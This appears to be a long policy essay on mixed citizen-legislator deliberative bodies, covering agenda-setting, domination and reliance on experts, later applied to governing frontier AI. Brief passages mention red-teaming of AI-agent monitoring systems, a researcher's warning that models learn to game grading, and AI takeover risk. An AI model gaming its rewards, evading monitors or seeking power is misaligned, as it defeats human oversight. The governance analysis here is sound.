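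Farrell and colleagues describe this as a shift from favouring reform to opposing it. But on these figures, support fell from 20 of 31 people to 17, so a majority still wanted change. The net change was three people, some of whom may have been politicians. A survey of 49 citizens and 31 politicians after the Convention ended gives slightly stronger evidence. Overall, politicians favoured constitutional change more than citizens did, but they were more reluctant about the electoral system than about other subjects. That contrast fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.064), and a difference of opinion between the two groups does not show that one persuaded the other.

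Opinion on same-sex marriage moved much further towards the politicians' view. All six politicians who answered before that weekend were in favour, and seven of the 11 members who had been opposed changed their minds. Farrell and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that politicians had caused such shifts. The members also heard speakers and talked to other citizens, and either could have changed their minds. The much smaller shift on electoral reform should not be confidently attributed to the politicians either.

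Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the politicians who joined the Convention were more liberal than other elected representatives, using a survey of candidates at Ireland's 2011 election. They combined 19 questions into one scale, on which a lower score meant more liberal views. The 13 politicians in the Convention who had answered the survey averaged 4.23, and 69 other elected representatives averaged 5.03. Scores varied so widely within each group that a gap this large would appear about one time in four even if the groups did not differ. For comparison, candidates from Labour and Fine Gael, the two parties then in government, averaged 1.96 and 8.17.

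Substitution seems to have widened the gap. Fifty-two members of the Irish parliament shared 29 seats, and those who attended were more liberal than the official membership (p = 0.058). Farrell and colleagues recommend choosing politicians at random in future. This would keep a determined group from getting in by volunteering, but some of those chosen might have no interest in being there. Most of the Turku councillors also volunteered, because they were interested in traffic and planning, so that experiment provides little evidence about reluctant politicians.

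Irish politicians probably had more influence over the Convention before it met, because the government chose eight of its ten topics.

### Trust and confidence

Sitting with politicians might change what citizens think of politics, even if it doesn't change their views on the topic under discussion. Värttö and colleagues tested this in Turku with surveys before and after the event. Support for citizen deliberation rose about as much in the mixed groups (0.44 points on a four-point scale) as in the citizen-only groups (0.49 points). Trust in political institutions barely changed in either.

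The mixed and citizen-only groups differed most clearly in external efficacy, the belief that the political system responds to what citizens want and do. It rose by 0.12 points in the mixed groups, from 2.699 to 2.819, and by 0.009 in the citizen-only groups. The difference between the two final scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.102), so the chapter does not claim that the councillors caused the gain.

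Comparing final scores may be too strict, because the mixed groups started slightly lower. The two gains differ by 0.111 points. Working back from the published p-values, that difference would probably be statistically significant if the study had measured only this outcome. But Värttö and colleagues measured ten outcomes, so one was more likely to appear significant by chance. People in the same small group also influence each other, so 84 citizens in eleven groups provide less information than 84 independent people would.

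Satisfaction with local democracy similarly rose from 2.60 to 2.81 in the mixed groups and stayed at about 2.65 in the others, but the groups again did not differ significantly afterwards. Supporters of mixed bodies would welcome such an effect if it were real. Värttö and colleagues also see a risk that citizens who come to think better of representative institutions will scrutinise them less. That would be a drawback in a body whose purpose is oversight.

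The other studies give little reason to expect large effects. In Korsholm, trust in municipal politicians fell from 5.14 to 4.96 on a ten-point scale and trust in the council fell from 5.34 to 5.13, though both falls could have been due to chance. Citizens there became a little less likely to think they knew more about politics than most people, perhaps because the merger was more complicated than they had expected. They also became more likely to think that voting makes a difference. Flinders and colleagues found no difference in efficacy between the two British assemblies.

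### Why the results differ

The four cases differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to credit any one feature of the design.

| Case | Citizens per politician | Time together | Subject | Did citizens feel dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2 | Weekends over 14 months | Constitutional reform | Mostly no, but more often on political reform |
| Southampton | 2 planned, more in practice | Two weekends | English devolution | More than in the citizen-only assembly |
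| Korsholm | About 3 | About two hours | Municipal merger | No more than politicians did |
| Turku | 4 | One online event | City-centre transport | No more than in citizen-only groups |

Many designers rely on the ratio of politicians to citizens to prevent domination. Some of those Carson spoke to would cut the politicians' share from Ireland's one-third to a fifth or a sixth. This would certainly reduce politicians' total share of the discussion. If each politician spoke 27 per cent more often than each citizen, as in Ireland, politicians would make about 30 per cent of the contributions with a quarter of the seats, as in Brussels, and about 20 per cent with a sixth. But a smaller share of politicians does not stop one of them from dominating a table. Southampton had very few politicians by the end and still had the most complaints.

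Farrell and colleagues suggest that the Irish members had time to get used to each other. The legislator John Lyons later told parliament that, at the first meeting, a citizen had asked everyone not to let the politicians do all the talking. Lyons feared a disaster, but he thought the tension eased that same day and that friendships later formed at every table. Time together cannot be the whole explanation. The Finnish groups met only briefly, and their citizens did not feel dominated. In Ireland, 12 per cent of answers reported domination on the first weekend and 20 per cent on the last one surveyed, when members should have known each other best.

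The use of facilitators does not explain the differences between the cases either, because all four used them in small groups. The facilitators in Southampton and Korsholm were students with some training, yet citizens in the two places reported different experiences. Some facilitators may have been better than others, but none of the studies tested this.

The politicians' stake in the subject fits the pattern better. Irish members reported more domination when they discussed how politicians are elected and how parliament works. In Southampton, local politicians discussed which bodies should hold power in their own area. The Turku councillors cared about traffic, but no transport scenario threatened their seats.

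Korsholm is the awkward case because the merger threatened the municipality that its politicians had been elected to run. The politicians talked more than their share, but citizens did not seem to object. Most participants opposed the merger, and citizens who agree with the councillor speaking have less reason to feel dominated. If supporters and opponents had come in equal numbers, the same amount of talk from politicians might have caused more resentment.

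Politicians have a stake in electoral systems and also know a great deal about them, so either could explain why they became more prominent on those weekends. Deliberations on frontier AI might separate the two. Few legislators know much more than other people about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so they would have less of an advantage in explaining it. But they would have a clearer stake in whether parliament, a minister or an independent regulator should be able to block a model's release.

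How well known the politicians are may matter too, though researchers disagree about whether prominence helps or hurts. Flinders and colleagues speculate that higher-profile politicians might have changed their results, and Farrell and colleagues take this as one possible reason why Ireland did better. Värttö and colleagues have the opposite worry, that citizens might treat national politicians differently from local councillors, who may have seemed much like the other participants. The Irish results are mildly encouraging, since some of the Convention's politicians were very senior. But Strandberg and colleagues cite an American field experiment in which members of Congress persuaded people at online town halls. A national body on AI would include national politicians, whom the randomised evidence from Turku does not cover.

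### Reducing the risk

Farrell and colleagues would not use mixed bodies for subjects in which politicians have a vested interest. Värttö and colleagues would brief politicians beforehand on how to take part, and hold the deliberation before their parties announce a position. The timing matters because a legislator who has already defended a policy in public will find it embarrassing to be persuaded by a citizen. A body on frontier AI would therefore meet before the government publishes its bill.

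Carson describes a more drastic option. The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian research organisation, designed a model for the New South Wales parliament in which politicians attend only the start and end of the process. Citizens would have most of the deliberation to themselves, but the politicians would miss the discussions that might have changed their minds and would have less reason to defend the recommendations later.

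A mixed body could also test for domination while it works. Brussels already changes its small groups every day, so on the first day organisers could seat citizens alone at some tables and with legislators at others, assigning the citizens by lot as in Turku. They could then compare the notes and a short survey from each kind of table before anyone drafts a recommendation. If only the mixed tables had moved towards the legislators' position, the members would find out while they could still reopen the question.

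## Who sets the question, and how does that shape the conclusions?

Politicians usually decide what a mixed body discusses, and the question they set can rule out some conclusions before the members hear any evidence. In Belgium, citizens can propose topics by petition, but parliament decides whether to accept them. Research on the wording of the question is limited to a few small comparisons, which suggest that it matters a good deal.

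Agenda setting covers the choice of topic, the wording of the question and the range of answers on offer. Six committees of the House of Commons chose the topic for Climate Assembly UK, a citizen-only assembly of 108 people that met in 2020. They asked how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, the date already in law, rather than whether 2050 was soon enough. Expert advisers then limited the main answers on road travel to three ready-made scenarios. According to *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025), votes split evenly between two of these, so the final report merged them. The merged version recommended ending sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and cutting car use by 2 to 5 per cent per decade. Members had voted on whole scenarios, so nobody can tell which parts they wanted.

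### Ireland's list of topics

The Irish government gave the Constitutional Convention eight topics. Three concerned voting: the electoral system, the voting age, and whether citizens living abroad could vote for president. The others were same-sex marriage, blasphemy, the length of the president's term, women's participation in politics, and women's place in the home and in public life.

The list came from a compromise between the two parties that formed the government in 2011. According to Saintraint and Suiter, in *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives*, Fine Gael had promised a citizens' assembly on electoral reform, while Labour wanted politicians, experts and citizens to draft a new constitution. The parties agreed on a mixed body with a list of separate constitutional issues, which left out the larger question of whether Ireland needed a new constitution.

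Saintraint and Suiter interviewed 13 politicians and four organisers, and found that parties often refer a subject to an assembly when they cannot agree on it. Same-sex marriage, for example, was a priority for Labour but divided Fine Gael. In 2016 the Greens, then in opposition, got climate change onto the next assembly's agenda by amending the resolution that set it up. Some of the politicians thought that referring disputed subjects to assemblies let governments avoid their responsibilities.

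Small parties can therefore get an awkward topic onto the agenda. But when all the main parties agree on a subject, against the wishes of many voters, it has no such sponsor. If the government and the opposition both wanted rapid AI development, neither would have much reason to ask citizens whether development should slow down.

After finishing the eight topics, the Convention's members had limited time for others. They held public meetings around the country and called for online submissions, then chose parliamentary reform and economic, social and cultural rights. The government later carried out some of the proposals on parliamentary reform but rejected the proposals to write economic, social and cultural rights into the constitution. Farrell and colleagues conclude that control of the agenda stayed "firmly in the hands of the political elite".

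The length of the list also mattered. The earlier Canadian and Dutch assemblies spent months on electoral reform alone, while the Convention had about one weekend per topic. A government could avoid an inconvenient proposal by giving a body so many topics that its members had no time to develop one.

### The citizens' route in Belgium

In Brussels, anyone who wants to propose a topic needs 1,000 signatures from residents aged 16 or over. Once a proposal has 100, it can appear on the parliaments' participation website for a year to collect the rest. The president of the parliament decides whether a proposal is admissible, on the advice of the enlarged bureau, a group of legislators who manage the parliament's business.

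Vrydagh and colleagues list three grounds for ruling a proposal inadmissible: it is offensive or contrary to fundamental rights, it falls outside the region's powers, or it asks a closed question. The enlarged bureau can also reject a proposal in exceptional cases, for instance because the calendar is full or a study of the same subject is under way. The full parliament then has two months to vote on an admissible proposal and must publish its reasons if it votes no. The liberal party MR, then in opposition, objected that these rules gave the president and the enlarged bureau too much power over the choice of topics.

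The first successful petition, with 1,431 signatures, asked for empty housing to go to homeless people. Parliament voted unanimously, with 83 members present, for a wider question, which noted that the region had at least 5,313 homeless or badly housed people and asked what would solve the problem for good. The petitioners got their subject onto the agenda, but their solution became one option among many. The parties had hoped to launch the scheme with a citizens' proposal, but they put their own topic, 5G, first because the region would soon have to write rules on it.

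Wallonia's first deliberative committee also began with a proposal from a citizens' group, which had several thousand supporters. The support committee, the contractor Dreamocracy and parliamentary staff reworded it without any legislators. They wanted a question broad enough for every member to contribute to and precise enough to produce concrete recommendations. Derenne and colleagues, who made up the support committee, admit that these aims can conflict.

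The rewording took some control away from the petitioners. The organisers explained the change to the group's spokesperson and invited the group to present its reasons on the first day, but Derenne and colleagues think it would probably have preferred the original wording, which thousands of people had backed. None of those people had backed the new version. Derenne and colleagues still consider the rewording necessary, though they were judging their own work. They recommend warning petitioners about possible changes as soon as parliament invites proposals. Parliament could also let petitioners publish a response next to the final question.

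### When a different question gives a different answer

France held a climate convention of 150 citizens at about the same time as the British assembly. Its question was how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in the spirit of social justice". A civil society group had negotiated this wording with the government after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a planned rise in the carbon tax. The words "at least" allowed members to go beyond the target, and the mention of social justice gave them a reason to discuss who would pay.

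The French members proposed a law against ecocide (severe destruction of the environment) and extensive regulation of advertising. The British members mostly assessed options that experts had prepared. In their last session they could add their own proposals. Two called for net zero before 2050, and neither won a majority. Demski and colleagues warn against reading this as an informed rejection of faster action, because the members had heard no evidence for an earlier date, but a government could easily cite the vote that way.

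The two assemblies differed in more than their questions. The French members wrote their own measures, could suggest speakers and were more supportive of climate policy than the French public. The wording didn't determine everything either, since fairness became an important theme in Britain although the question never mentioned it.

*Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* (Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan, 2014) tested what happens when people consider a technology alongside its alternatives. Earlier studies had mostly assessed geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, without comparing it on equal terms with other responses. Many favoured stratospheric aerosol injection, which would put reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Bellamy and colleagues asked 13 citizens and 12 specialists to compare aerosol injection with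 six other courses of action, including offshore wind, voluntary energy saving and business as usual. Both groups rated it near the bottom.

Part of this effect is arithmetic, because one scheme has to come first on a list of only geoengineering schemes, however little people like it. The men in the study preferred aerosol injection to capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they would have ranked aerosol injection second of three on a list of only the geoengineering schemes that everyone assessed. But nobody in the study started from such a narrow list, so the study cannot show how much of the contrast with earlier work came from the wider question.

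Public Agenda, a US organisation, came closer to a controlled experiment with eight focus groups on reforming Social Security, the US public pension system. Four groups received two opposing arguments, as in a typical media debate. The other four received a short neutral introduction and three approaches, with the trade-offs of each. The moderators did not know what the study was testing. According to The Communication Initiative's *Beyond Debate*, people who saw three approaches asked more questions about the problem and suggested more solutions. Those who saw a debate complained more about corporate greed and government corruption, and tended to wander off the subject. The extra background may explain some of the difference, and the study compared how people talked rather than what they concluded.

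Better evidence may come from Poland. In *From Remit to Output*, Szymaniak-Arnesen notes the lack of systematic comparisons between broad and narrow questions and plans to compare 384 recommendations from nine local climate assemblies. The assemblies had similar designs and worked under the same national laws, so the effects of their different questions should be easier to isolate.

### Three questions about the same AI model

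Suppose a parliament wants advice on AI models above some capability threshold, such as the ability to do most of an AI company's research without human help. It could ask a mixed body any of these questions.

| Question | What it assumes | Possible recommendations | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we allow companies to train such models? | Someone can measure the threshold, and training is the right stage at which to intervene | Allow it or forbid it | Permission with conditions; separate rules for release |
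| Under what conditions should we allow it? | Some set of conditions would make the training acceptable | Safety tests, licences, access for independent evaluators, triggers for a pause | An unconditional ban |
| How should we share the benefits? | Training will go ahead, the benefits will be large, and someone else is dealing with the risks | Taxes, a public investment fund, cheap access for schools and hospitals | Any limit on training |

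Only the yes-or-no question lets a majority refuse outright. It works badly for members who would allow training after successful safety tests, because they have to guess which answer is closer to their view, and two people with identical opinions could vote in opposite ways. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) advises against yes-or-no questions for assemblies. In Brussels, a petition with this wording would be inadmissible because the question is closed.

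If parliament asks what conditions the training should meet, members who oppose the training can still demand something no company can yet provide, such as proof that people would remain in control of the model. In practice, this would ban the training. But the government could later say that the members had accepted the training in principle and then relax the condition, much as it could misread the British vote on net zero.

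The question about benefits would probably suit AI companies best. Members asked only about benefits could spend several weekends designing an investment fund without discussing whether the risk was worth taking. Benefits should still be part of the discussion, because people can't judge how much risk to accept without knowing who stands to gain.

All three questions also take the threshold as given, so a member who thinks today's models already need limits has nowhere to say so. A more open wording, similar to the ones Brussels has used, would be "How do we want to deal with AI models more capable than today's?" A supporting note could state that members may recommend a ban, a delay, conditions or no new rules, and may also propose limits on existing models. DemocracyNext suggests putting the trade-offs in the question or in such a note, and testing the wording on someone outside the organising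 group. The note might explain that a delay could postpone medical advances but give researchers more time to make the models safe.

A broad question can also cause problems, because members may run out of time or produce recommendations too general to use. A vague remit can also give politicians a reason to cancel an assembly. Welp reports in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism* that Geneva's parliament called off a citizens' assembly planned for 2026 on the grounds that it lacked a clear mandate.

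### Safeguards

A parliament could leave the wording to an independent panel, as Wallonia did, but keeping politicians out does not guarantee an open question. The academic advisers who helped design the British climate question worked to the politicians' specifications. On frontier AI, many people with the technical knowledge to advise on the wording will have worked for an AI company or campaigned against one. Citizens from an earlier mini-public could balance them.

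In Belgium's German-speaking community, a standing council of citizens chooses topics, and separate citizens' assemblies deliberate on them. Junius (2025), in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, found that dividing power between several bodies makes the system harder for powerful groups to capture. The complicated procedures still leave openings for those groups, and the lack of media coverage makes interference harder to spot. Junius relied on interviews about how vulnerable the system seemed, so the study does not show how well it would withstand a serious attempt to capture it.

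Members also need a chance to widen the question while they still have time to study what they add. The Irish members had to finish eight set topics first, and the British members received no further evidence on their late proposals. A mixed body on AI could vote after its first session on whether to widen the question, and keep a day free for evidence on any addition. A majority of the citizens should be enough to pass the change, since the legislators' parties will already have influenced the original question.

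Letting members remove subjects would be riskier. The French organisers dropped a planned discussion of the carbon tax after some members objected, even though a rise in that tax had set off the protests that led to the convention.

Brussels already publishes its reasons for refusing a citizens' proposal. It could also print the original question beside the final one and explain each change. This would not stop a determined majority from rewording a question, but it would let journalists and members check the changes. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, argues that evaluations should cover both how well a mini-public's members deliberate and how it is governed, including who sets its remit. Parliament would therefore need an evaluator who had no part in writing the question.

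The Brussels rules on conflicts of interest need extending too. An official checks the citizens' profiles for conflicts before the work begins, and the bureau rules on doubtful cases. This check does not cover legislators, because they get their seats by belonging to the standing committee. A body on frontier AI could require legislators to declare any shares in AI companies, any campaign donations from those companies and any large data centres in their constituencies. Those with a substantial interest could stay out of decisions about the question.

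This would not deal with interests that all legislators share, such as protecting parliament's powers or the system that elected them. If the question is whether parliament or an independent regulator should be able to block an AI model, legislators should not control the wording at all.

Citizens have interests as well. In Ireland they were less willing than politicians to lower the voting age or give emigrants a vote, and Farrell and colleagues point out that both changes would dilute the power of existing voters. On AI, some citizens will fear for their jobs and others will own technology shares. Excluding everyone with such an interest would leave a very unrepresentative panel, so it makes more sense to exclude only people with direct ties to AI companies and ask the rest to declare their interests.

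## How much do the members depend on the experts who brief them?

Members rely heavily on experts for facts and for ideas about what to recommend. There is less evidence that particular experts can steer members' opinions, at least when members question experts with different outlooks. The studies that measure this influence all cover citizen-only bodies, so claims about the effect of adding legislators are mostly inference.

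On frontier AI, members would probably rely more on briefings they cannot check than they would on most subjects. A member who doubts a transport planner can go and look at the road, but nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model without the company's permission.

### How briefing works

Organisers or an advisory panel usually choose the experts. A supervising board drew up the list of witnesses for three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scotland in 2013 and 2014. Each jury had 15 to 18 members and heard five witnesses: one meant to be neutral, two in favour of wind farms and two against. Witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, and a question session of about 20 minutes followed. They answered leftover questions by email before the jury's second meeting, two or three weeks later. Nine other mini-publics on environmental subjects also usually had five witnesses, and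 jurors never chose the initial ones.

The Scottish organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven witnesses, all of them men. One was a board member who stepped in because nobody else would. Witnesses received their expenses but no fee, which favours people with a professional stake in the subject. The three who spoke for wind farms all worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body.

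Ireland's 2016–2018 citizens' assembly heard 40 experts in medicine, law and ethics on abortion, along with 17 lobby groups and six women affected by the constitutional ban, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. On climate change, it heard 15 speakers over two weekends. Nine came from research institutes and government agencies, and the others were advocates and practitioners, including a firefighter who had set up a carbon-neutral fire station. Members could propose speakers, and the organisers invited some of those proposed, but an advisory group of six experts chose most of the speakers.

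In Wallonia, members of the deliberative committee on how citizens should take part in politics could suggest experts at the first session. The committee heard a philosopher, a political scientist, a journalist, constitutional lawyers who disagreed with each other, and people who had taken part in similar schemes. But the timetable was very tight, and many of the experts invited said no because they had too little notice, did not understand what the committee wanted from them, or thought the subject lay outside their field.

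Derenne and colleagues found that the speakers' professions varied more than their messages. Most speakers were used to working on citizen participation and described existing schemes. Their criticisms were mainly about how to run them. Only one, at the end of the third information session, asked whether citizens should take part at all. Most members still seemed satisfied with the information.

Members may be satisfied with one-sided briefings, because people can judge what they hear more easily than they can notice what is missing. Members of a body on AI could hear from a company researcher, a professor, an independent evaluator and a regulator, and feel well informed, without learning that all four thought frontier development should continue.

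Derenne and colleagues recommend contacting possible experts while the organisers are still wording the question, and asking what each could contribute. They also recommend looking beyond academics, and using the official report to publish the reasons experts give for refusing to take part. On AI, publishing refusals would show the public which companies had declined to send anyone.

### What happens when the experts change

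Over a weekend in March 2021, researchers tested experts' influence on an online mini-public in Finland that discussed pandemic restrictions. They divided 70 citizens into two groups of 35. One group questioned a law professor and a sociologist on Saturday and two health experts on Sunday, and the other group met the same experts in the reverse order. The law professor and the sociologist were more critical of strict measures, while the health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules.

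There were no lectures or briefing papers. Small groups wrote the questions and ranked them by priority, and each expert had about two minutes per answer. After Saturday, the group that had met the health experts was more in favour of binding rules over recommendations. This shift disappeared on Sunday, after the group had heard from the other two. On a 50-point index of support for restrictions, the two groups' changes differed by less than a point on each day, which could easily have been chance.

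So the order of the experts made little difference once everyone had heard all four. But if the event had ended on Saturday, one group's advice would have leaned towards the health experts on at least one question. A body that runs out of time before hearing the other side could have the same problem.

With 35 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The participants were also unusually well educated, with 64 per cent in the highest of three education levels, compared with 23 per cent of the population. And because every participant heard all four experts, the experiment could not measure how much the four together influenced opinion. For instance, all four said that Finland had coped relatively well with the virus, and this design would not have revealed it if they were wrong.

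Müller, Kennedy and Maher (2023), in *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, studied what the Irish assembly discussed after hearing from experts. They transcribed more than 380,000 words by computer and measured how often each topic came up. Experts' contributions structured the later discussions without dominating them. This measures attention rather than agreement, since a member who attacks an expert's proposal is still talking about the expert's topic. Members also reacted less strongly to female experts, which suggests that they were responding to more than the content of the evidence.

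The Irish assembly's work on climate provides the clearest evidence of dependence. Speakers put forward about 60 policy options, and all 13 of the assembly's recommendations matched an expert's proposal. The assembly was likely to recommend options that several experts supported or that one expert pushed hard. *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings* (Muradova, Walker and Colli, 2020) found a similar pattern. One member remembered citizens asking the experts to "tell us what to advise". The advisory group also helped to draft the recommendations, and one of its experts said the group had raised most of them.

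This does not prove that the citizens simply deferred, because a list of 60 options will include most of the sensible ideas, and the members still had to choose among them. But they were free to add their own ideas, and none of those reached the final list. A lack of time was probably part of the reason, as both citizens and experts thought two weekends were far too short.

Members of Britain's climate assembly met over six weekends, and their small groups hardly discussed the experts' information. It is unclear how much the experts influenced the result. Counting how often members refer to a briefing would not be enough to measure this influence, because experts can also help choose the options members vote on.

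### Learning and deference

Members learn from an expert when they can explain the reasons for a conclusion and say what would change their minds. They defer when their only reason is that the expert said so. Some deference is unavoidable and harmless, but deference becomes a problem when members take an expert's word on how much risk is acceptable, or wrongly believe they have understood something.

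By the end, 71 per cent of one group of Finnish participants and 86 per cent of the other said they understood the restrictions better than before. Yet their average score on a test of ten factual statements rose by only about 0.7 points, from 32 out of 40. That starting score left limited room for improvement, and the test may have missed much of what they learned. Even so, organisers should not treat members' confidence as proof that a briefing worked.

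People without technical training can still judge several things about an expert:

- **Consistency.** Members can check whether an expert's answers fit together, and whether they match what the expert or their employer has said elsewhere. A consistent expert can still be wrong.
- **Interests.** They can ask who pays the expert and what the expert would lose if the body recommended strict rules. But the people with the strongest interests, such as a company's engineers, may also know the most.
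- **Track record.** They can compare an expert's past predictions with what happened. This doesn't help with a prediction that falls due after the body has reported.
- **Disagreement.** They can find out whether other experts dispute a claim, and whether the dispute is about facts or about values.

Members mostly have to trust that someone ran a test as described, that it covered the right danger and that the published results are typical. In Scotland, some witnesses made unsupported claims. The organisers had asked for their slides beforehand, but nobody sent any. The witnesses didn't help sort good evidence from bad, because each thought their own was sound and doubted their opponents'.

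### Do legislators reduce the dependence?

Legislators probably help members get evidence more than they help them understand it. The Turku experiment did not measure how much members depended on experts, so this judgment rests on what legislators can do elsewhere.

Legislators are used to questioning witnesses and often know the lobby groups behind them, so they may notice when someone avoids a question. A parliament could also give a mixed body the power that many parliamentary committees have to demand documents and testimony, which a citizen-only assembly could usually only request. On AI, this power could matter more than skill in questioning, since a single member of Congress got little by writing to Anthropic.

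Few legislators could tell whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good. Many will have heard about AI mainly from companies and campaign groups that want to influence them. If a legislator explains the evidence to the others at their table, as councillors did in Turku, citizens may come to depend on the legislator as well as the expert. In Wallonia's small groups, legislators sometimes responded to issues that other members raised. Facilitators could send those issues to the experts instead, and let citizens write their questions before legislators add theirs.

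### Evidence inside AI companies

AI companies hold the incident logs, the unreleased models and most of the test results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as a way to check safety claims and protect against blind spots. How well this works depends on what evaluators can see and publish.

In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). OpenAI had given METR access to the model and to the raw text of its reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account before publication. A member of a mixed body could not tell from the published account whether the approval process had changed it.

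METR had more information when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on a draft of an internal review, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of the report. METR tries to point out where its conclusions rest on evidence that readers cannot see.

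METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. This is useful because members can learn whether the missing material matters from someone who has read it. They still have to trust METR, and METR has to trust that the companies showed it everything relevant.

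Evaluators with closer access can find things they could not have learned from any document. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged wider access in September and later published details. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

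Some redactions are justified, because a full account of a security flaw would help people exploit it. Delays could be a bigger problem for a mixed body, which has a fixed calendar. If a company asks an evaluator to wait a month, the report may come out after the members have voted.

Companies do publish unflattering material about themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found Anthropic's August report informative and sometimes alarming, and thought better of the company for it, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Members would have to make the same assumption, and would have less time than he did to study the 186-page report.

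### When AI experts disagree

Outside experts would give the members differing views of the danger. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

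That same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they think that how soon AI's effects arrive will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations change. They want institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

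In a few weekends, a mixed body could find out where the two sides disagree, but not which side is right. Both sides expect rapid progress, so members would gain little by asking whether AI will improve. They could instead ask whether an AI system could gain power before organisations adopt it. If it could, slow adoption would offer little protection against a takeover. Members could also ask each expert what evidence within the next year would change their mind, and which precautions they would support even if the other side turned out to be right. Independent testing might have support from both sides, while a long pause might not.

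Members would then have to decide what to give up to guard against a danger that experts rate so differently. That decision depends on values as much as facts, and no expert can make it for them. A precaution halfway between two experts' views would be a poor compromise, because it may be too weak to prevent a takeover and would still mean giving up a lot if no takeover was ever going to happen.

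### Two briefing programmes

Suppose a mixed body has two weekends to hear evidence on the question "How do we want to deal with AI models more capable than today's?" The organisers could rely mainly on company staff, who know the models best. Or they could call independent evaluators and experts who disagree with each other, and give every member the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to read. Its contributors include people from universities, think tanks and Apollo Research.

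| Stage | Company staff | Opposed experts and evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The companies' risk reports and safety frameworks | The international report, and a page from each witness |
| First weekend | Researchers from three companies give talks and demonstrate models | Experts who disagree about the main dangers answer members' questions |
| Second weekend | Company policy staff present options and take questions | Evaluators explain what they tested and what they could not see; company staff respond; members call further witnesses |
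| Drafting | Presenters advise on the recommendations | Independent staff check facts only |

If company staff ran the briefings, members would probably learn a lot about how the models work and come away satisfied, as most did in Wallonia. If the members behaved like the Irish assembly, most of their recommendations would come from options the presenters had mentioned. Those options wouldn't necessarily be lenient, since some company leaders have called for slower development. But members might never seriously consider a measure that no company wants, such as a ban on training models above a certain capability.

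The Finnish results suggest that which side spoke first would matter little in the second programme, as long as members heard everyone before voting. Members would also have more options to choose from. But they might find the disagreements confusing, and two weekends could be too short to work through them. All the Scottish witnesses interviewed saw problems with a debate between supporters and opponents, and most thought it too simple for a subject with more than two sides.

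Even the second programme would depend on the companies, because evaluators cannot report on systems they were not allowed to test. It therefore needs company staff as witnesses. These predictions also rest on research about wind farms, climate policy and the pandemic, where much more of the evidence was public, so members might defer to experts more on AI than those studies suggest.

### Which remedies would help?

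The Finnish experiment supports combining contrasting experts with questions written by the members, though it cannot show which of the two produced the result. The evidence for the other remedies is mostly organisers' experience.

Letting members call witnesses can reduce the organisers' control. According to *The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, members of the 2025 Dutch climate assembly decided as far as possible which information they received and which experts they invited. But newcomers may not know whom to ask at the start, and they may choose people who share their views. In the Get to Know Nuclear citizens' juries, organisers partly solved this by picking the first witnesses and letting jurors choose later ones from a list of people who had contributed to a public inquiry. A body on AI could do the same, provided the organisers contacted the people on the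 list months ahead and left half a day free for them. Companies could still refuse to send anyone, but a parliament's power to summon witnesses would help.

Pairing experts who disagree works best on specific claims. One pair could discuss whether current tests can detect dangerous capabilities, and another whether a pause in one country would achieve anything. This avoids classing every expert as for or against AI. Equal time can make a rare opinion look common, so each expert should say how many of their colleagues agree with them. If each pair wrote down beforehand what they agreed on, members could spend their time on the disagreements.

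Witnesses can disclose their interests with little effort, and members clearly want to know them. Jurors in Scotland questioned whether the supposedly neutral witness really was. Witnesses on AI should declare their employers, shares, grants and any agreement that limits what they may say. Even then, members won't know how far to discount what they hear, and most well-informed witnesses on frontier AI will have something to declare. Evaluators, for example, need the companies' permission to do their work, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

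Independent technical staff could help members with claims they cannot judge themselves. In the Scottish juries, two organisers acted as information officers. They answered questions using only the jurors' handbook and the witnesses' presentations, and sometimes challenged the group when it agreed too easily. They were useful, but people in this position can influence the result. A parliament could hire two or three specialists for a body on AI and negotiate their access to unredacted reports. The specialists could then tell members what kind of information a company had removed and whether that information would change the report's conclusion. They should keep a public record of their answers, so that witnesses can correct mistakes, and leave the drafting to the members.

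When nobody can check a claim in time, members can still make a recommendation that does not depend on it. If a company says its safeguards work but the evaluators' report is late, members could recommend that the company wait until the report is public. The company would then have a reason to release the evidence sooner.

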